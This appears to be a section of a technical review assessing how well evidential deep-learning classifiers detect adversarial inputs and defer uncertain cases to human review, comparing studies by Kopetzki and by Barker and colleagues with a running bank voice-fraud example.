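### Why a wrong label comes with strong evidence

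Some researchers expected evidential networks to detect attacks on their own. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018) describes them as more robust because they produce less evidence and more uncertainty on adversarial examples. *AEGIS* (2026), a system for detecting attacks on vision sensors, relies on a similar argument, that adversarial inputs often lie outside the training distribution and so should produce less evidence. The operator can then send the uncertain cases to human review. But the evidential classifier in *AEGIS* is trained to sort inputs into six adversarial categories, so an attack of a kind it was trained on resembles its training data.

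The expectation also overlooks what the attacker optimises. Suppose the attacker tries to make the network's error as large as possible, measured by minus the logarithm of the correct label's mean probability. If the bank's network has evidence $e_w$ for the wrong label and none for the right one, the right label has a probability of $1/(2+e_w)$, and the error is

$$\ln(2+e_w)$$

This is 0.69 when there is no evidence and 3.09 when $e_w$ is 20. An attacker who only wants a wrong label therefore has a reason to create strong evidence for that label. Doing so lowers the vacuity, even if the attacker doesn't know that the monitor measures it.

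### Attacks on the label

Kopetzki and colleagues tested four kinds of network that output a Dirichlet distribution, including Sensoy's evidential network. Their main uncertainty score was differential entropy, which is high when the distribution is spread out. They limited each attack by a radius, the largest distance allowed between the original and altered inputs.

On CIFAR-10, the evidential network's score separated altered images from unaltered ones with an AUPR of 48.4 per cent at the smallest radius and 42.5 per cent at the largest. With equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, chance would be 50 per cent, so the score was of no use as an alarm. In one example, the network correctly classified a photograph of a frog, then classified altered versions as a deer or a bird with similar or greater certainty.

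Two other networks did even worse at large radii, with AUPRs of 31.2 and 31.4 per cent. With equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, the AUPR is $1-\ln 2$, or 30.7 per cent, when every altered image is scored as less uncertain than every unaltered one. These networks were therefore more certain about nearly all the altered images than about the unaltered ones. A monitor could in principle treat unusually high certainty as suspicious, but an attacker who knew this could aim for ordinary certainty.

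Two of the four networks, however, detected altered images better under a weaker, single-step attack. Conflict detected adversarial images well in the small digit and traffic-sign experiment by Huang and colleagues, but that attack also took only one step, which is a reason for caution about the result. Large changes were easier to detect in sensor readings from electric motors, where the network that estimates the density of the training data reached an AUPR of 99.0 per cent at the largest radius. These readings have no fixed limits, so a large change can move an input far from all the training data, where the estimated density is low.

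### Attacks on the uncertainty score

Kopetzki and colleagues also attacked the differential entropy itself. In one test they altered familiar images to make them look unfamiliar, and in another they did the reverse. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar ones were photographs of house numbers. The table gives the evidential network's AUPRs in per cent.

| Radius | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
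|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting attacks on the label | – | 48.4 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 44.5 | 42.5 |
| OOD detection, familiar images altered | 80.3 | 62.4 | 45.4 | 21.7 | 17.9 | 16.5 | 15.6 |
| OOD detection, unfamiliar images altered | 80.3 | 58.2 | 46.5 | 34.6 | 28.0 | 23.9 | 21.0 |

Chance is lower than 50 per cent in the last two rows because the two groups differ in size. Several networks ended at exactly 15.4 per cent, which looks like the lowest possible score, from a completely reversed ranking. If so, about 28 per cent of the images counted as positive, and chance is also about 28 per cent. On this reading, at a radius of 0.5 the evidential network was only slightly better than chance when the attacker altered unfamiliar images, and already worse than chance when the attacker altered familiar ones.

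In the bank, the first kind of attack would send ordinary customers to the staff, and the second would let an unfamiliar sound through without human review. None of the four networks resisted either attack on these images. The comparison did not include an ordinary softmax classifier, so it can't show whether softmax confidence would have resisted the attacks better or worse.

### Training with altered inputs

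A common defence is to add altered examples to the training data. Kopetzki and colleagues tried this with label attacks, attacks on the differential entropy, and random noise. Training with label attacks made the labels more robust but did not help any of the networks detect such attacks.

They then tested whether the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar images was robust. They used randomised smoothing to avoid depending on one attack. This method adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the majority verdict. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image within a certain radius can alter that verdict. The table shows the percentage of images for which the evidential network's verdict was both correct and guaranteed, at two noise levels.

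| Training | Familiar, noise 0.1 | Unfamiliar, noise 0.1 | Familiar, noise 0.5 | Unfamiliar, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.2 | 54.9 | 13.1 | 94.3 |
| With attacks on the label | 29.4 | 96.6 | 2.4 | 100.0 |
| With attacks on the entropy | 38.6 | 77.9 | 1.0 | 99.8 |
| With random noise | 58.9 | 92.9 | 63.9 | 85.6 |

A score near 100 per cent on unfamiliar images means little if the score on familiar images is near zero, because a monitor that always deferred would get the same result. The imbalance can also be reversed. At a noise level of 0.2, the network trained with attacks on the label scored 84.2 per cent on familiar images but only 8.4 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

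Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that each network is robust on either familiar or unfamiliar data, and that robustness on both is hard to achieve. Their results for random noise are more encouraging than this conclusion, since the evidential network improved on both kinds of data at the lower noise level. But randomised smoothing tests a network with random noise, which favours a network trained on noise.

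### Conflict between altered copies

Barker and colleagues change how the monitor uses the trained network without changing the network itself. Their method, C-EDL, makes five copies of an image and alters them with small rotations, shifts and added noise. The network produces Dirichlet parameters $\alpha_k$ for each copy. C-EDL lowers the total evidence, and so raises the vacuity, if these parameters differ between copies or if those for a single copy support several classes about equally.

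The first measure of conflict is how much each class's parameter varies between copies. If $\mu_k$ is the mean of $\alpha_k$ over the copies and $\sigma_k$ its standard deviation,

$$C_{intra}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

Another measure compares the classes within each copy and then averages over the $T$ copies:

$$C_{inter}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left[1-\exp\left(-\beta\sum_{j<k}\left(\frac{\min(\alpha_j,\alpha_k)}{\max(\alpha_j,\alpha_k)}\cdot\frac{2\min(\alpha_j,\alpha_k)}{S}\right)^2\right)\right]$$

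Each term uses the parameters and the total $S$ of one copy, and β is 1.5 in the experiments. C-EDL merges the two measures into a single score and uses it to shrink the average parameters $\bar\alpha_k$:

$$C=C_{inter}+C_{intra}-C_{inter}C_{intra}-\lambda(C_{inter}-C_{intra})^2,\qquad \tilde\alpha_k=\bar\alpha_k\,e^{-\delta C}$$

With the chosen values of λ = 0.5 and δ = 1, the score simplifies to

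$$C=C_{inter}\left(1-\frac{C_{inter}}{2}\right)+C_{intra}\left(1-\frac{C_{intra}}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the bank makes four copies of a call with a computed hiss. The network assigns evidence of 20 to "genuine" and none to "spoofed" on two copies, and the reverse on the other two. Each copy has a vacuity of 0.09. Averaging the parameters does not change the vacuity, but it moves the mean probability of "genuine" to one half. $C_{intra}$ is 0.91, $C_{inter}$ is almost zero and $C$ is 0.50, so the conflict step raises the vacuity to 0.15. A threshold on the confidence of the averaged prediction would also have deferred this call, without any measure of conflict.

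### What the conflict score measures

$C_{inter}$ does not separate conflict from ignorance. It uses the parameters $\alpha_k$, which are 1 when there is no evidence, so two labels without evidence count as perfectly balanced. $C_{inter}$ is 0.78 both for the two seconds of static, which give no evidence for either label, and for the suspicious minute of speech, which gives evidence of 20 for each. With ten classes, it is 0.93 for an input without evidence but only 0.75 for one with evidence of 100 for each of two classes. This may not matter if the bank defers all such calls, but the bank can't use the score to decide which ones to pass to the fraud specialist.

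The adjusted numbers can also fail to be valid masses. For the static, both parameters fall from 1 to 0.62. The formula then gives a belief of −0.30 in each label and a vacuity of 1.61. A bank could still rank calls by these numbers, but they no longer have the meaning premise 1 requires.

Barker and colleagues offer a proof that $C$ lies between 0 and 1 and never falls when either kind of conflict increases. The proof assumes that the standard deviation of positive numbers can't exceed their mean, which is false. For the values 101, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the standard deviation is 40 and the mean is 21, so the ratio is 1.90. If both labels had such values, each with its evidence on a different copy, $C_{intra}$ would be 1.90 and would add only 0.09 to the score, whereas a $C_{intra}$ of 1 adds 0.50. Very unstable evidence can therefore raise the score less than moderately unstable evidence does.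 Capping $C_{intra}$ at 1 would solve the problem.

### How far coverage falls

Barker and colleagues compared C-EDL with other evidential methods over ten runs. Their main attack changes the image in many small steps that follow the gradient of the network's loss. The table gives coverage in per cent. "Smoothing", an earlier defence by Kopetzki's group, takes the median uncertainty of 50 noisy copies of an image. "Dropout copies" are repeated runs on one image with MC dropout.

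| Method | Digits: familiar | Clothing: OOD | Clothing test: attacked | CIFAR-10: familiar | House numbers: OOD | House-number test: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 96.6 | 2.5 | 52.2 | 67.3 | 10.9 | 20.0 |
| Smoothing | 96.1 | 2.4 | 48.8 | 65.6 | 10.4 | 3.3 |
| Dropout copies, averaged | 93.4 | 7.6 | 38.8 | 56.7 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Dropout copies, with conflict | 92.1 | 1.8 | 21.6 | 47.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
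| Transformed copies, averaged | 94.9 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 60.5 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Transformed copies, with conflict (C-EDL) | 94.2 | 2.0 | 15.5 | 54.7 | 4.7 | 1.3 |

On handwritten digits, C-EDL cut coverage of attacked images from 52.2 to 15.5 per cent, while coverage of familiar images fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

Coverage of familiar images fell much more on CIFAR-10, from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent, so people would have to review nearly half of the ordinary images. Coverage of attacked images fell from 20.0 to 1.3 per cent, but smoothing had already brought it down to 3.3 per cent while keeping familiar coverage at 65.6 per cent. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, C-EDL cut attacked coverage from 14.0 to 3.2 per cent and familiar coverage from 63.3 to 53.2 per cent.

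A relaxed version of Sensoy's network did better than C-EDL on photographs of flowers. It decided more of the familiar images (64.8 per cent against 47.5) and fewer of the attacked ones (1.3 per cent against 1.9).

As with Tong's networks, it would be fairer to compare the methods when each accepts the same share of familiar images. Instead, each method uses the threshold that best separates familiar from unfamiliar validation images. A bank would not have recordings of the unfamiliar sounds it will receive later, so its threshold would probably work less well. The comparison also leaves out an ordinary softmax classifier that averages its predictions over the same copies.

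The attacked images seem to be unfamiliar ones that the attack tried to pass off as familiar. In the digit experiment with the smallest change, the plain evidential network decided 1.2 per cent of the attacked images, which is close to its 2.5 per cent on unaltered clothing and far from its 96.6 per cent on digits. If the attacked images are unfamiliar, deferral is the right response to all of them, and the results do not cover the customer whose genuine recording someone has altered. Low coverage would leave her waiting for a member of staff, whereas the ideal monitor would recognise her.

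### How much the conflict step contributes

C-EDL first averages over several slightly transformed copies of the image and then adjusts for conflict. On digits, nearly all of the improvement came from the averaging, which brought coverage of attacked images down to 16.4 per cent. The conflict adjustment lowered it by a further 0.9 points, but this difference could easily be chance because the results varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 6 points.

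The conflict step made a larger difference in other settings. With dropout copies, it cut attacked coverage on digits from 38.8 to 21.6 per cent and lowered familiar coverage by only 1.2 points. With transformed copies and the strongest single-step attack, it cut attacked coverage from 6.2 to 0.7 per cent. On CIFAR-10 with house numbers, it cut attacked coverage from 2.4 to 1.3 per cent, but also lowered familiar coverage by 5.8 points.

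The effect may be modest partly because the adjustment is limited. If $C$ is at most 1, the parameters keep at least 37 per cent of their value, so a network that starts with a great deal of evidence still has a lot left. Also, $C_{inter}$ is high when there is little evidence, so part of the adjustment only lowers totals that were already low.

The choice of transformation mattered more than the conflict step. Barker and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with one kind of transformation at a time.

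| Copies | Familiar, averaged | Attacked, averaged | Familiar, with conflict | Attacked, with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 96.4 | 43.4 | 96.5 | 42.2 |
| Shifts of up to 2 pixels | 92.8 | 11.7 | 91.8 | 8.9 |
| Rotations of up to 15 degrees | 94.8 | 6.3 | 94.3 | 4.1 |
| Rotations of up to 30 degrees | 87.4 | 1.5 | 84.0 | 1.0 |

Rotations of up to 15 degrees gave an attacked coverage of 4.1 per cent, far better than the 15.5 per cent for the standard mixture of all three transformations at the same familiar coverage. Using 50 copies instead of five also helped the standard mixture. Its attacked coverage fell to 4.3 per cent and its familiar coverage to 90.8 per cent, while computing time rose from about 5 to 48 seconds.

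### Why a detector needs an adaptive test

To fool a plain classifier, an attacker only needs to cause a wrong label, but to fool a monitor that can defer, the attacker must also keep the alarm score low. In a standard attack, the attacker pursues only the wrong label, so a detector may catch the attack simply because the attacker ignored the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker pursues both goals and takes every step of the defence into account. Kopetzki and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

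Barker and colleagues describe three standard attacks. Two follow the gradient of the network's loss, and the third turns random pixels black or white. None of them takes the transformed copies or the conflict score into account, and the rotation results suggest that this matters. A change computed for an upright digit apparently loses much of its effect when the digit is rotated by a few degrees, but an attacker who knew about the rotations could look for a change that still works after rotation. Coverage on attacked inputs might then stay near 15 per cent or return to 52 per cent, and the experiments don't show which.

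The results also depend on the strength of the attack. The attacks on CIFAR-10 images had a radius of 0.1, an average of about 0.002 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Kopetzki and colleagues used radii up to 4 on the same photographs, and most of the evidential network's decline came at radii above 0.1. On digits, the plain evidential network decided only 1.5 per cent of attacked images at a radius of 0.5 but 52.2 per cent at a radius of 1, so a defence can look safe when tested just below the strength at which it fails.

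An attack on an evidential network can also fail even when the network isn't robust. Pandey and colleagues proved that the main loss has no gradient when the network outputs no evidence, so an attack that follows this gradient has no direction to move in. With ReLU units, the gradient is exactly zero. With softplus, the smooth function that C-EDL's networks use, evidence of $s$ multiplies the gradient by $1-\exp(-s)$, or about 0.01 when the evidence is 0.01. Many attacks rescale small gradients, but rescaling can't help if the gradient is zero. The attacker could still succeed with a different objective or starting point, so a failed attack from a low-evidence input is weak support for robustness.

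The attacks on differential entropy by Kopetzki and colleagues come closer to an adaptive test because they target the score the detector uses. They are evidence that an attacker can raise or lower the uncertainty of a plain evidential network. C-EDL applies its threshold to the same kind of score after averaging and adjusting. Those extra steps may make the attacker's task harder, but measuring how much harder would require an attack on the complete method.

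A telephone fraudster usually can't see the bank's network or compute its gradients, so a standard attack may be more realistic than an adaptive one. But the fraudster can call repeatedly. If the monitor handles 15.5 per cent of attacked calls without human review and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five calls avoids review is 57 per cent. If this coverage falls to 1.25 per cent, about 13 calls give the fraudster the same chance of avoiding review as one call at 15.5 per cent. Limiting the number of attempts could therefore protect the bank as much as a large improvement in the uncertainty score.
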